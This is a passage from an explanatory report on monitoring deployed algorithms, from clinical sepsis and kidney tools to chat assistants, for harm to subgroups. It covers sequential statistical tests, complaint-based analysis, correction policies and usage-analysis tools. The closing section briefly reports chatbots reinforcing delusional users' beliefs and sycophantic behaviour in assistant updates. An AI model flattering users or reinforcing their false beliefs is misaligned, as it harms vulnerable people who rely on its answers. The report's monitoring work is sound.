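The model missed half of these cases, but eight cases are far too few to raise an alarm. If the true miss rate is 40%, the auditor will need about 140 cases on average to reach $20, and about one time in ten she will need more than twice that many. If the rate is 50%, she will need only about 47 on average. With a single planned comparison, she would have to wait for the full sample even if the harm were much larger than she had expected.

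The two methods weigh each case almost identically (the logarithms of 4/3 and 6/7 are the CUSUM scores before rounding), but betting is better for finding harm that was there from the start, and the CUSUM chart is better for finding a later decline. Suppose the model misses 30% of cases for the first 500 cases and 40% after that. By the time of the change, the auditor's money will typically have shrunk to about $0.00002, and she will need about 600 more cases to reach $20. The chart with a limit of 20 will need about 79 at most, because its score can't fall below zero. The auditor can reduce this delay by betting less after losses. *Bet Imaginatively* develops a strategy for choosing the size of the bets and proves that it eventually finds the best size.

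An auditor who tests several groups has to raise the limit. With 20 groups, the limit for each would be $400 instead of $20, and reaching it would take about 270 cases per group at a 40% miss rate.

### When outcomes come late

Neither method can count a case until its outcome is known, which takes three years for the kidney tool. Feng, Phillips and colleagues (2022), in *Clinical artificial intelligence quality improvement*, suggest watching an early indicator, an outcome that can be measured soon and is expected to predict the later one. A hospital using a model that predicts whether patients will survive 30 days could track how well it predicts five-day survival, and would learn of a problem 25 days sooner.

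Researchers who use an early outcome to judge a treatment must meet strict conditions. Feng and colleagues argue that monitoring doesn't need conditions as strict, because a false alarm is much less serious than approving a useless drug. That is reasonable for false alarms, but an early indicator can also give false reassurance, especially if the system changes the indicator without changing the outcome.

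Suppose 100 of a group's 1,000 flagged patients would die within 30 days, 40 of them in the first five. Alerts get the sickest patients into intensive care, which keeps 20 of those 40 alive for another week but saves none of them. Five-day deaths fall from 40 to 20, while 30-day deaths stay at 100. If only group A's patients get intensive care, the system will appear to help group A more than group B when judged by five-day survival, although it has saved nobody in either group. Five-day survival can also miss harm, such as third-week deaths among patients whom a system sent home too early.

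The auditor can protect against this by continuing to collect the later outcome and checking in each group whether the early one still predicts it. In the example, the share of 30-day deaths that occur in the first five days falls from 40% to 20% after launch, so the auditor would see within weeks that the indicator had become unreliable. For the kidney tool, the same check would take years, so the evidence for an early indicator would come mostly from data collected before the tool existed.

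### Alarms that need no outcomes

A hospital can also monitor a model's inputs and predictions. Feng and colleagues point out that control charts for inputs work even when outcomes are hard to measure or slow to appear. The kidney tool, for example, normally flags 20% of group B. If a laboratory changed how it reported a blood test and the share flagged fell to 15%, the auditor could detect the drop with about 470 patients, without needing any diagnoses.

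Such an alarm shows that something has changed, but the change may be harmless. Group B's patients might be healthier than before. Dolin and colleagues therefore propose three stages. The hospital first tests whether the data have shifted, then tests whether the model's performance has dropped by more than an acceptable amount, and finally identifies which subgroups the drop affects. The second stage still needs outcomes, but the hospital can collect them for a targeted sample.

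Agreement between models is another signal that doesn't require outcomes. *Operationalizing Real-Time Monitoring of Clinical AI* (Fang, Cheuy and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for monitoring AI that looks for brain bleeds on scans. Five other models read the same scan, and the share that agree with the main model gives the radiologist a measure of how far to trust it. This requires no access to the main model's internal workings, so it suits commercial products.

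In tests on nearly 3,000 scans, warnings that other models disagreed with the main model were useful when the main model had reported a bleed. When it had reported a clear scan and bleeds were rare, false alarms often outweighed the benefit. Suppose the main model calls 1,000 scans clear and ten of them contain a bleed. If the other models disagree with 60% of its errors and 10% of its correct readings, the radiologist gets 105 warnings, and only six concern a real bleed.

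A hospital could chart the rate of disagreement for each patient group, but agreement is weak evidence that a model is right, because models trained on similar data can make the same mistakes. For example, five models trained to predict health spending would probably have agreed with the Optum algorithm about who needed care. The monitoring system itself also performed unevenly across gender, age and racial groups. Fang and colleagues think this was probably because some groups were underrepresented in the training data or differed from the patients in it.

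These alarms also miss any bias present from the first day. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy* (Guan, Bates and Zhou, 2025) defines drift in inputs and outputs as a difference from an earlier period, and a decline in performance as a drop below the level measured at validation. If the kidney tool has always missed 40% of cases in group B and 30% in group A, its inputs, predictions and miss rates can all stay constant for years. The Optum algorithm could likewise have kept predicting costs accurately and never triggered an alarm.

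A CUSUM chart has the same weakness if the auditor uses a group's own past as the baseline. Roy and colleagues used the average gap in the first eight batches of patients, so a gap that existed at launch would have counted as acceptable. The auditor can avoid this by comparing each group with another group or with a fixed standard, such as the 30% acceptable miss rate in the examples above.

### Learning from reports when the number harmed is unknown

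All of these methods need the system's records, which people outside the organization rarely have. Outsiders may instead have reports from people who believe the system harmed them. These reports alone don't give a harm rate, but *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence* (Dai et al.) shows that they can reveal whether one group suffers more harm than average. The method compares a group's share of the reports with its share of the system's users.

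Suppose 10% of a bank's loan applicants belong to a certain group, but 70 of 400 complaints (17.5%) come from it. The group is overrepresented by a factor of 1.75. Either its members experience more harm, or they file more reports for each harm. The exact relationship is:

relative risk = (share of reports / share of users) ÷ (group's reports per harm / average reports per harm)

Relative risk is the group's rate of harm divided by the average rate for all users. If the group is overrepresented by at least a factor *β*, and its number of reports per harm is at most *b* times the average, its relative risk is at least *β*/*b*. With *b* at 1.25, the bank's applicants in this group experience harm at least 1.75/1.25 = 1.4 times as often as average. The auditor doesn't need to know how many people were harmed, but she has to assume a value for *b*, which she can't estimate from complaints alone.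 If *b* could be as high as 1.75, the complaints are consistent with no extra harm.

With stronger assumptions, the auditor can estimate the actual rate of harm in the group:

rate of harm ≥ (*β* − *f*) / (*t* − *f*)

Here *t* is how often harmed members of the group report, and *f* is how often unharmed members do, each divided by the average reporting rate for all users. In the paper's example, *β* is 1.5, *t* is 2 and *f* is 1, so at least half the group has suffered harm. But this minimum is very sensitive to false reports, and drops to 17% if *f* is 1.4.

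Because reports arrive one at a time, Dai and colleagues test for overrepresentation sequentially. In one of their tests, the auditor starts with $1 and bets that each report will come from a given group. Suppose the group makes up 5% of users and she wants to know whether it files more than 10% of reports, twice its share. With the largest bet the method allows, a report from the group multiplies her money by 1.9, and any other report multiplies it by 0.9. To test 29 groups with a 10% overall chance of a false alarm, she flags a group only when her money from betting on it reaches $290. If 40% of reports come from the group, that will take about 30 reports in all.

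### The vaccine and mortgage tests

Dai and colleagues first tried their method on a harm that doctors already knew about. COVID-19 vaccines raise the risk of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle, in young men. They took reports of myocarditis from the US Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System (VAERS) in the order they arrived in 2021, and compared 29 groups defined by age and sex. They used the betting test and two versions of a test that counts each group's reports. The quicker of the two counting tests controls false alarms only approximately. The table shows how many reports each test needed before it identified men aged 18 to 29.

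| Overrepresentation tested (*β*) | Quick counting test | Strict counting test | Betting test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 34 | 69 | 61 |
| 2.5 | 49 | 74 | 69 |
| 3.0 | 70 | 111 | 80 |

With *β* at 2, the alarm would have come between February 22 and March 28. The alarm for boys aged 12 to 17 would have followed in May, the month regulators authorized a vaccine for 12- to 15-year-olds.

This is a small number of reports, but the researchers knew which side effect to look for. They suggest that an administrator could have learned which one from the case studies doctors published in early 2021. The order of the reports also helped, since few young teenagers could get the vaccine in the early months. When the researchers shuffled the reports, the betting test identified a group by the 100th report in about 80 of 100 trials, and the strict counting test did so in about 20. The result also relies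 on an assumption about false reports. With *β* at 2, an alarm shows that a group has some real cases only if its unharmed members report at no more than twice the average rate for everyone.

The second test concerned mortgages, where the differences between groups were smaller. Dai and colleagues used 2019 data on about 183,000 applicants at three large US lenders and compared 115 groups defined by race, sex and age. They counted a rejection as a harm when the applicant had a healthy ratio of debt to income. No real complaints existed, so they simulated three kinds of reporting behavior. In the first, 90% of rejected applicants with healthy finances complained, but only 10% of those with the worst finances did. In the second, every rejected applicant complained. The third reversed the first pattern, so most complaints came from people who hadn't suffered this harm.

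The table gives the betting test's average results over 100 trials. Relative risk here is the true value for the first group the test identified.

| Who complains | Reports needed, *β* = 1.2 | Relative risk | Reports needed, *β* = 1.8 | Relative risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly applicants with healthy finances | 638 | 1.70 | 16,425 | 1.98 |
| Everyone rejected | 519 | 1.65 | 9,977 | 1.89 |
| Mostly applicants with poor finances | 403 | 1.65 | 4,629 | 1.76 |

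(In the first row, one of the 100 trials with *β* at 1.8 had not raised an alarm after 40,000 reports.)

The test usually found groups that did face more of these rejections, even when most complaints were misleading. But the mathematical guarantee was much weaker than these results. In the first scenario, one group filed 1.4 times the average number of reports per harm, and in the third, one filed 2.7 times. With *b* at 2.7, even *β* = 1.8 guarantees a relative risk of only 0.67, which doesn't show extra harm. In one setting, with *β* at 1.6 and complaints mostly from people with poor finances, the groups that the quick counting test identified first had an average relative risk of only 1.05.

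Dai and colleagues recommend starting with a low *β* and retesting the same reports with higher values, which their method allows without extra false alarms. They note that if two groups are equally overrepresented, the tests will identify the larger one first. Small groups are therefore still at a disadvantage in report-based monitoring, as they are in outcome records.

### Harms that people don't report

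Reports can't reveal a harm if the people affected don't know an algorithm was involved or can't attribute the harm to it. This was the case with the kidney tool and probably with the Optum algorithm, whereas a mortgage applicant at least knows that the bank turned him down.

Some groups also complain less than others, perhaps because they don't speak the language of the complaint form, expect no response or fear the consequences. Suppose a group experiences harm twice as often as average but files half as many reports per harm. Its share of reports will then match its share of users, and collecting more reports won't reveal the problem. The *β*/*b* rule guards against mistaking frequent complaints for frequent harm, but not against missing harm that a group under-reports. News coverage of one group's problem may also skew the comparison by prompting its members to report more.

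An organization can reduce some of these problems by telling people that a system is in use and asking them about it directly. *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (Dai, Raji and colleagues, 2025) describes a Mozilla study in which volunteers installed a browser extension to report YouTube videos they regretted watching. YouTube had recommended a disproportionate share of these videos, and people who didn't speak English had the worst experience. The paper also describes FairFare, a project that collects pay data from rideshare drivers and has influenced legislation. Volunteers may differ from other users, but both projects could calculate rates because they collected data systematically instead of waiting for complaints.

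### Vaccine reports and AI incident databases

VAERS shows what a reporting system needs to detect harm to a subgroup. Patients can submit reports, while manufacturers and health professionals are legally required to report certain events. Each report names a vaccine and gives the patient's age and sex, and separate government data show roughly how many people in each group got vaccinated. Officials look for side effects that appear unusually often. But the public reports don't include race, so Dai and colleagues couldn't check for racial differences, and they had to use separate figures for age and sex to estimate how many young men had received a vaccine.

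Medical-device reporting in the US also combines mandatory and voluntary reports. Manufacturers must report deaths and serious injuries that their devices may have caused, and hospitals have similar duties. But the number of people who have used a device is often harder to find than the number who have had a vaccine, and a report may include little information about the patient. That makes it difficult to calculate any group's share of users, which the comparison requires.

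Among the main AI incident databases, the AI Incident Database accepts public submissions, the OECD's monitor collects news stories automatically, and MIT's AI Risk Repository labels incidents from the AI Incident Database. An entry is usually a news event involving any AI system, such as the New Orleans police using facial recognition software in a way that city rules banned. Analysts can count these events by type and severity, but they can't calculate a group's share of the reports about one system or compare it with that group's share of users.

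Collecting individual complaints is not enough. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau passes each complaint it receives to the company concerned, which must respond. Academic researchers have found worrying patterns by analyzing these complaints together, but Dai, Raji and their co-authors knew of no enforcement action or legislation resulting from these patterns. By contrast, officials routinely analyze reports to the US Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System (VAERS) as a group, and have discovered several side effects as a result.

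An AI reporting system could follow the vaccine model if each report included the system's name and version and the person's relevant traits. The operator would also have to publish how many people in each group the system affects. A lender might need little more than a complaint form and a table of applicants. Chatbots raise further problems because a report may concern a long private conversation. In the June 2026 version of their paper, Dai, Raji and their co-authors wrote that they knew of no public system of this kind in mainstream use for AI.

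## Investigating a warning, correcting the system, and who must do it

When a chart raises an alarm for one group, the hospital doesn't yet know whether the model is at fault. Suppose the share of recorded sepsis cases that a model misses in group B has risen from 30% to 40%. The table gives five possible causes, each of which could produce this rise on its own.

| Cause | How the miss rate could reach 40% | Data to check |
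|---|---|---|
| Recording | A new screening form adds 17 mild cases, all unflagged, so the model misses 47 of 117 | Number of recorded cases, and a sample of charts judged by the old rules |
| Patient mix | The model misses 50% of cases in cancer patients and 20% in others, and cancer patients go from a third of cases to two-thirds | Miss rate within each type of patient |
| Measuring devices | New devices make ten sick patients look healthier, so they no longer trigger alerts | Device readings paired with a more accurate test |
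| Staff response | Staff stop acting on some alerts, so 25 flagged patients never get the cultures and antibiotics that would make them count as sepsis cases | Log of alerts and what staff did |
| Model | A software update moves ten sick patients' scores below the threshold | Old patient data scored again with the new version |

The auditor should check for the causes in roughly this order, because an error in the records would spoil every later comparison and the first two checks need only data the hospital already has. She shouldn't stop at the first cause she finds, since two or three can occur together.

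### Separating the causes

Reviewers can check the records by applying the same definition of sepsis to charts from before and after the alarm, without knowing the model's scores. If the miss rate is still 40%, the auditor next checks whether the patients explain it.

Dolin and colleagues distinguish three ways patient data can change. In covariate shift, the mix of patients changes, but patients with the same recorded traits have the same risk as before. In label shift, the outcome becomes more or less common, but the patients who have it show the same mix of traits as before. In concept drift, patients with the same traits now have a different risk, perhaps because treatment has changed.

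Label shift changes positive predictive value but doesn't change sensitivity. If a model catches 60% of cases and flags 10% of healthy people, its positive predictive value is 40% when one patient in ten has the disease and 24% when one in twenty does. That drop isn't evidence that the model has become worse. A higher miss rate needs another explanation, such as the shift toward cancer patients shown in the table. The alarm would still not be false in that case, because the model would be missing half the cases in cancer patients, and the auditor would have found a more specific subgroup to help.

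Measuring devices can be less accurate for one group than another. A pulse oximeter, for example, estimates blood oxygen by shining light through a finger, and skin color can affect the reading. *Artificial intelligence and digital health equity* cites research by Sjoding and colleagues showing that the devices' errors differ by race and that missed low oxygen levels are linked to a higher risk of death.

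Suppose a pulse oximeter shows 92% for a patient whose true oxygen level is 88%. A model that uses the reading will underestimate the patient's risk. If the hospital also uses the reading to decide who counts as seriously ill, the patient may never be recorded as a missed case, and the audit will undercount the model's misses. Retraining on the same readings can't fix this. An arterial blood test gives an independent measurement, but doctors mostly order it for patients who already look sick, so the auditor needs paired oximeter and blood test results from a planned sample of each group. A measurement error present since launch can explain a lasting gap between groups, but it can't explain a sudden widening of that gap unless the devices or the patients have changed.

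The log of alerts shows whether staff have started responding differently to one group. To check the model itself, the auditor can run stored patient data through the old and new versions. For devices that adapt to new data, Coleman and Pencina (2025), in *Targeted Postmarket Surveillance*, recommend doing a similar check routinely by rerunning the manufacturer's original test data, often at first and less often if the results stay stable. This would detect a changed model with little effort, but it would miss concept drift, because the test patients never change, and it would repeat any bias in the original test set.

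### Matching the response to the cause

If the records are at fault, the hospital should correct them and leave the model alone. Otherwise, it has five main options.

Changing the threshold is the quickest correction, and it suits a model that ranks a group's patients well but gives them low scores. In Tuttle and colleagues' sepsis data, the model had an AUROC of 0.87 for patients under 34 but missed 65% of their cases. If a lower threshold for these patients raised sensitivity from 35% to 60% and the false-positive rate from 1% to 5%, staff would catch about 17 more cases per 10,000 patients in this group and get about 400 more false alarms. A hospital could reasonably accept or reject that trade.

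When a model accurately predicts the wrong thing, the right response is to change its prediction target, as was done with the Optum algorithm. Retraining suits concept drift, but it needs recent outcomes that the model hasn't distorted, and there may be too few of these for a small group. If the scores are accurate but staff act on them less often for one group, the hospital should change the workflow, for example by sending alerts to a pharmacist as well as a nurse.

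Whether to withdraw a tool depends on what people would get without it. A patient whose sepsis the model misses is usually no worse off than if there were no model, unless staff take the absence of an alert as reassurance. Switching the model off would do little for that patient and would take useful alerts away from others. By contrast, switching off a tool that selects people for tax audits or rejects their loan applications stops the harm it causes directly. The hospital, agency or bank still has to ask whether whatever replaces the tool would treat the group any better.

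### Acting on weak evidence

An investigation of a small group may end without a clear answer. In the smallest racial group at Mass General Brigham, a ten-point gap in miss rates would mean about eight extra missed sepsis cases a year. An auditor might think there is a 30% chance that such a gap exists and need another year of data to be more certain.

In the meantime, a nurse could review the group's patients who score just below the threshold, which would take 200 hours over the year. Assume that these reviews would catch the eight extra cases if the gap is real and achieve nothing if it isn't. Waiting then costs 2.4 missed cases on average (30% of eight), while acting costs 200 hours, with a 70% chance that they are wasted. If the hospital would spend 100 hours of nursing time to catch one case, the probability at which acting becomes worthwhile is:

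cost of acting / loss prevented if the harm is real = 200 / (8 × 100) = 25%

At a probability of 30%, the hospital should start the reviews, even though the evidence is far too weak to pass a significance test. A response that takes 600 hours would need a probability of 75%. It therefore makes sense to begin with quick, reversible steps and save time-consuming ones for when the evidence is stronger.

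The 30% is a judgment, not a p-value. The auditor can base it on how often similar alarms have turned out to be real, then check whether the decision changes at 15% or 50%. Here the decision would change at 15%, so the hospital should put some effort into getting the estimate right.

### Checking a correction: race and kidney function

Even a well-founded correction can fail to help, or can help some people and harm others. The clearest evidence comes from a formula much simpler than most AI systems. Doctors judge kidney disease by the estimated glomerular filtration rate (eGFR), which measures how well the kidneys filter blood. Laboratories calculate it from a blood test, age and sex, and until recently also from race. The two most common equations raised the estimate by 21% or 16% for Black patients, which made their kidneys look healthier (Cusick, Chertow and colleagues, 2024, *Algorithmic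 Changes Are Not Enough*). If a transplant program starts counting waiting time when eGFR falls to 20, the 16% adjustment would have raised a Black patient's estimate from 18 to about 21 and delayed the start of that count.

A new equation for estimating kidney function, introduced in 2021, left out race, but its errors still differed by race. It underestimated kidney function in Black patients and overestimated it in others.

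Cusick and colleagues tested whether the change affected care at Stanford, using records of 547,194 patients. The new equation lowered Black patients' estimates by an average of 10% and moved 18% of their measurements to a more severe stage of disease. Under the new equation, Black patients had 34 referrals to kidney specialists per 10,000 patients each quarter, compared with 38 expected from the trend under the old one. They had 188 visits to these specialists per 10,000 patients each quarter, compared with 189 expected.

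The study therefore found no sign that the new equation led to more specialist care, but it couldn't rule out a modest effect. Only 5% of the patients were Black, and the 95% interval for referrals ran from a 43% fall to a 23% rise. Most of the changes in stage were also between the two mildest stages, where a doctor might not refer anyone. And by 2023, the typical wait between a referral and a visit had grown from 32 days to 100, so more referrals might not have produced many more visits. (The researchers adjusted for these waits.)

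Evidence about diagnosis is more encouraging. *Chronic Kidney Disease Diagnosed Earlier, Especially in Black Patients* (Bartelt, Piff and colleagues, 2023) reports that Black patients' average eGFR at first diagnosis rose from 52.3 in 2018 to 55.2 in 2022. But a federal program to improve kidney care began in 2019, so the new equation may not have caused the rise.

The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network, which sets rules for US transplant waiting lists, went further in 2023 by requiring kidney programs to give back waiting time that Black candidates had lost because of the old equations. Khazanchi and colleagues compared transplant rates before and after this policy among 181,314 candidates, according to HealthDay (2026). More than 21,000 candidates gained an average of 1.7 years of waiting time, and the policy was associated with 5.3 more transplants per 1,000 listings of Black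 candidates (Mass General Brigham's *National Policy to Remedy Harms of Race-Based Kidney Function Estimation*).

Other candidates' chances of a transplant didn't fall. Khazanchi cautioned that this may be because more kidneys became available (Oza, 2026, *Removing race from kidney function algorithm helped more Black patients access transplants*). If so, the same policy could lower other patients' chances in a year with fewer kidneys.

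The policy also did not reach many of the people it was meant to help. At the center studied in *A Single-Center Assessment of the Race Neutral eGFR Calculation*, 274 Black patients were eligible for extra waiting time. Only 109 received it, and 104 lacked the laboratory records needed to support a claim. Patients who had seen doctors regularly were more likely to have those records, so the remedy for a biased measure depended on access to care, just as the Optum score had.

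Later in 2026, the gains had leveled off. Pranav Garimella, chief medical officer of the American Kidney Fund, told HCPLive in *OPTN Policy Gave Back Time, Increased Transplants for Black Kidney Candidates* that the policy had repaid a historical debt, but that getting onto the waiting list was still the main obstacle. A hospital that checked only the first year's results would have expected too much from the correction.

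### One correction, several outcomes

A lower kidney estimate helps a patient who needs a transplant, but it can count against one who needs a drug that is risky for people with weak kidneys. Removing race from the equation also appeared to reduce access to chemotherapy, according to Disabled World's *Health Care Algorithms in Racial and Ethnic Disparities*, which reprints a University of Pennsylvania news release. This evidence is thin, but the mechanism is plausible enough that an auditor should check every decision that uses a corrected score. These checks will matter more if pharmacies adopt race-free eGFR for medication decisions, as the National Kidney Foundation (2026) and pharmacy organizations urged in June.

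Removing race from an equation can also make its predictions worse for the group the change is meant to help. The Association of Health Care Journalists' *New study suggests that sometimes, a race-based algorithm could improve health equity* describes an experiment in which a colorectal cancer equation without race predicted Black participants' risk less accurately and classed fewer of them as high-risk. If doctors had used it to recommend screening, fewer Black patients would have been screened. Abdalla, James and colleagues (2026), in *The subtleties of abolishing "race correction" in clinical artificial intelligence*, argue that deleting race is not enough because the remaining data still reflect past bias.

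The dispute over lung tests is mostly about consequences. The old and new equations predict illness and death about equally well, but they classify people differently. The Association of Health Care Journalists' *How to cover the new race-free lung function calculator* cites an estimate that switching to the new equations would add a label of obstructive lung disease for about 2.6 million Americans and remove it for about 565,000. These labels affect disability payments and eligibility for jobs such as firefighting, so someone who gains a payment may also lose a job. The Department of Veterans Affairs has questioned the estimates.

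The change has made little practical difference in other settings. *Impact of Adopting the Race/Ethnicity-Free 2021 CKD-EPI Equation on Cardiovascular Risk Stratification* found that the new kidney equation barely affected the detection of kidney disease or the grouping of patients by heart risk in a multiethnic European group.

More medical fields and organizations are giving up tools that adjust for race, according to KFF's *The Movement to Remove Race From Clinical Decision-Making Tools* (2026), published in November. Race-free equations for heart disease risk became standard in March 2026, a doctor wrote in Undark's *Medicine’s Move Toward Race-Neutral Risk Assessments* (2026). But adoption of the kidney equation was still uneven in October, five years after its release (McGovern, 2026, *From Equation to Equity*).

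### Who checks

Nong and colleagues (2025) analyzed a 2023 survey of 2,425 US hospitals, about 65% of which used predictive models. McDill (2025), in *New study analyzes hospitals’ use of AI-assisted predictive tools*, reports that 61% of hospitals had tested their models for accuracy and 44% for bias. The 44% probably covers only hospitals that tested all or most of their models, because a federal analysis of the same survey, *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025), gives the same figure for that group. The table shows the federal analysis's figures for hospitals that used predictive AI.

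| | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Tested all or most models for accuracy | 63% | 71% |
| Tested at least a few for accuracy | 80% | 82% |
| Tested all or most models for bias | 44% | 57% |
| Tested at least a few for bias | 73% | 74% |
| Monitored all or most models after launch | Not asked | 58% |
| Monitored at least a few after launch | Not asked | 79% |

Testing is becoming more thorough, but the figures come from hospitals' own reports. Only about half of hospitals answered the 2024 survey, and 21% of those using predictive AI didn't know whether they had tested for bias. The percentages also don't show how hospitals tested. A hospital could report a bias test whether it compared AUROC once before launch or examined three years of outcome data for each group.

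Small, rural and independent hospitals were less likely to test their models. Nong points out that these hospitals often buy models designed for patients unlike their own. Their patients are therefore more exposed to this kind of harm, and the hospitals are less likely to find it.

Responsibility inside a hospital can also be unclear. In 2024, 74% of hospitals using predictive AI made more than one body accountable for evaluating it, most often a special committee or department leaders. Several reviewers may catch more problems, but after an alarm each may assume another is investigating. A hospital should name one person who must respond and can change the threshold or switch off the model.

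Manufacturers do less after release. A review cited by Dolin and colleagues found that only 9% of AI healthcare tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had a surveillance plan. Of the AI devices the FDA had cleared by July 2023, 5.2% had reported adverse events and 5.8% had been recalled (*Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices*). These low rates are weak evidence of safety. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* found that many entries in the FDA's adverse event database were missing, vague or misleading, and that the database does not record whether a model's training data represent its patients.

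### How much monitoring should the law require?

Section 522 of the US Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act lets the FDA order a manufacturer to collect data on a medical device already on sale. But Coleman and Pencina wrote in September 2025 that the agency regards this power as limited and lacks the resources to expand such surveillance significantly. The EU's AI Act has a broader provision that requires developers of high-risk systems to monitor how those systems perform after release.

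Dolin and colleagues want monitoring to be standard for clinical AI. They argue that hospitals now check performance sporadically and by hand, so patients may suffer significant harm before anyone notices a decline. The late discovery of the Epic sepsis model's high miss rate supports their argument.

Coleman and Pencina would instead focus on devices that can give different outputs for the same input and could seriously hurt patients. They warn that broader rules would delay useful devices and add costs that large health systems can absorb more easily than small ones. It is also unclear what a broad rule should require. *Monitoring performance of clinical artificial intelligence in health care* (Andersen, Birk-Korch and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 39 publications on monitoring methods and found that only nine reported using or testing a method in a clinic.

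Cost is a good reason to set priorities, but unpredictability is a poor way to choose them when the concern is harm to subgroups, because a predictable formula can still be biased. Version 1 of the Epic model was a fixed formula that gave the same score for the same inputs. The old kidney equations consistently underestimated how ill Black patients were. It would be better to set priorities by how much a decision affects people, how many people it affects and how long the outcome takes to appear.

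Coleman and Pencina propose a shared registry in which health systems using the same device would pool summary results without exchanging patient records. This would help with subgroups whichever systems the law covers. If the summaries included counts of cases and missed cases for each group, small hospitals could contribute to comparisons they could not make alone. Every operator could also keep scores, software versions and staff responses at little cost, even for systems that nobody yet plans to audit. Without those records, an investigator who gets a warning three years later may be unable to tell whether the model was faulty, the device was faulty or staff ignored an alert.

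## What an assistant's conversations can and cannot reveal

A hospital that gets a warning about a sepsis model can look up each alert and check whether the patient had sepsis. The developer of a general-purpose assistant, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT or Anthropic's Claude, can store every conversation but rarely learns what happened to the user afterwards. If an assistant tells someone that a symptom can wait, for example, the record usually doesn't show whether that person later fell ill.

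An audit of a sepsis model relies on five things that an assistant lacks.

| Sepsis model | Assistant | What the developer could supply |
|---|---|---|
| One task | Thousands of tasks, from coding to legal advice | A separate audit of one kind of request, such as questions about symptoms |
| A recorded outcome | A conversation that ends | Follow-up surveys of users who agree to them |
| Patients with medical records | Accounts with few known traits | Traits that users volunteer, or estimates from their names |
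| A version that stays fixed for years | Frequent updates | A log of which version gave each answer |
| Similar patients without alerts | No similar people without answers | Random assignment of users to different versions |

Any large developer can choose a task, log versions and randomize between them. But frequent updates seriously complicate detecting slow harms. OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o, then a main model behind ChatGPT, in about a year, according to its *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). At that pace, a harm that takes three years to appear would span about 15 versions. Comparing versions also can't reveal a harm that they all cause. Data on outcomes and users' traits are harder to get, so most of what developers publish comes from the conversations alone.

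### Automated summaries of usage

Anthropic built a tool called Clio to study how people use Claude without having staff read their conversations. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe how it works:

1. A model reads each conversation and answers set questions about it, such as what the user wants, leaving out private details.
2. Software groups conversations with similar answers into clusters.
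3. Clio drops any cluster with too few conversations or accounts.
4. A model writes a title and summary for each remaining cluster, and another check removes summaries that still contain private information.

The researchers tested Clio on 19,476 synthetic chats with known topics. It put 94% in the right category, compared with 5% for random guessing. Analyzing 100,000 conversations cost about $49, so a developer could afford to do it often.

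Clio can find patterns that no single conversation reveals. For example, it found many accounts asking Claude for search-engine keywords on the same topic. None of the conversations broke Anthropic's rules, but together they showed that someone was coordinating the accounts. An auditor could use the same approach to compare how often Claude refuses similar requests in different languages.

Small groups are likely to disappear at the third step, though. Suppose a study samples 250,000 conversations and drops clusters with fewer than 50. A group that makes up 2% of the sample has 5,000 conversations, so a problem that affects only this group must occur in at least 1% of them to be kept as its own cluster.

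In 2026, Anthropic renamed the tool Anthropic Insights and let outside researchers design studies with it. Teams from Stanford, Oxford and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, each analyzed about 250,000 conversations without seeing the text. Anthropic reports that the Stanford team found over half of the conversations involved consequential work, which affects others or is hard to undo. Bad advice could therefore do real damage, but the study can't show how the advice turned out.

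These clusters also can't reliably show how often Claude behaves badly. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) explains that if a researcher asks Claude to name a problem in every conversation, it will name one even when nothing went wrong. The instructions for writing summaries also favor clear descriptions of harm, so a summary may describe agreement with a user as "uncritical sycophancy". Anthropic had checked the tool's accuracy on topics, but not on users' emotions or Claude's behavior. Researchers can't read the conversations to catch such errors. Because each study draws a new sample, nobody can follow the same users over time.

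Anthropic recommends sorting conversations into fixed categories to measure how common something is, but a small percentage can represent very few conversations. Its *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) analyzed 250,000 conversations and reported that about 0.01% of US conversations asked Claude whom or what to vote for, and about 0.002% broke Anthropic's election rules. These shares represent at most 25 and five conversations, respectively. With only five, the true share could plausibly be from 0.0006% to 0.005%, and a group making up a tenth of users would typically account for none or one of them. Detecting a difference between a rate of 0.02% in one group and 0.01% in another would take about 235,000 conversations from each, by the formula for comparing two groups.

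### How many users show signs of crisis

OpenAI has published estimates for a much more serious problem. In OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), released that October, the company estimated the share of users who show each of three signs in a given week:

- possible psychosis or mania: 0.07%
- explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent: 0.15%
- heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT: 0.15%

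The Australian Psychological Society converted the suicide figure into 1.2 million people a week, which implies about 800 million users. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) reports that ChatGPT had more than 900 million weekly users by February 2026. If the share stayed the same, the weekly figure would be 1.35 million people. The total over a year would be higher, since different people are in crisis in different weeks.

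These are estimates of how many users seem to be in distress, not of how many ChatGPT has harmed. Someone may have been suicidal before opening the app, and the conversation may have helped. OpenAI also cautions that when events are this rare, even an accurate classifier (a model that sorts conversations into categories) can flag more people wrongly than correctly. It says later figures may not be comparable with these because its methods keep changing.

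The company also estimated that an update to GPT-5 cut by 65% the rate at which ChatGPT's responses fell short of the company's standards in conversations about suicide and self-harm. Clinicians who rated responses agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time, so part of any measured difference depends on who rates the responses.

OpenAI did not break down its results by age, language or any other trait. OpenAI's average, like the kidney network's overall miss rate, could hide a small group for whom nothing improved.

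OpenAI's February 2026 update described new tests that simulate long conversations about mental health and a planned feature to notify a contact chosen by the user, but it gave no new estimates of how many people were in crisis. In October, *ChatGPT's teen suicide safeguards failed to alert parents* (Chakarian, 2026) described a failure in the protections for teenagers and noted that OpenAI had released its first report on teen use.

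Conversations from people already known to be affected can show how a harm develops. Harrison Dupré (2026) reported in *Huge Study of Chats Between Delusional Users and AI Finds Alarming Patterns* that chatbots frequently reinforced these users' beliefs. Such conversations help investigators decide what to look for, but like complaints, they don't show how common the harm is.

### When the classifier works worse in one language

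A classifier that makes more mistakes in some languages or dialects can create a false difference between groups or hide a real one. For example, if the same share of users is in crisis in two language groups, a classifier that misses more crises in one language can make the rate look lower in that group.

| | Language A | Language B |
|---|---|---|
| Users | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
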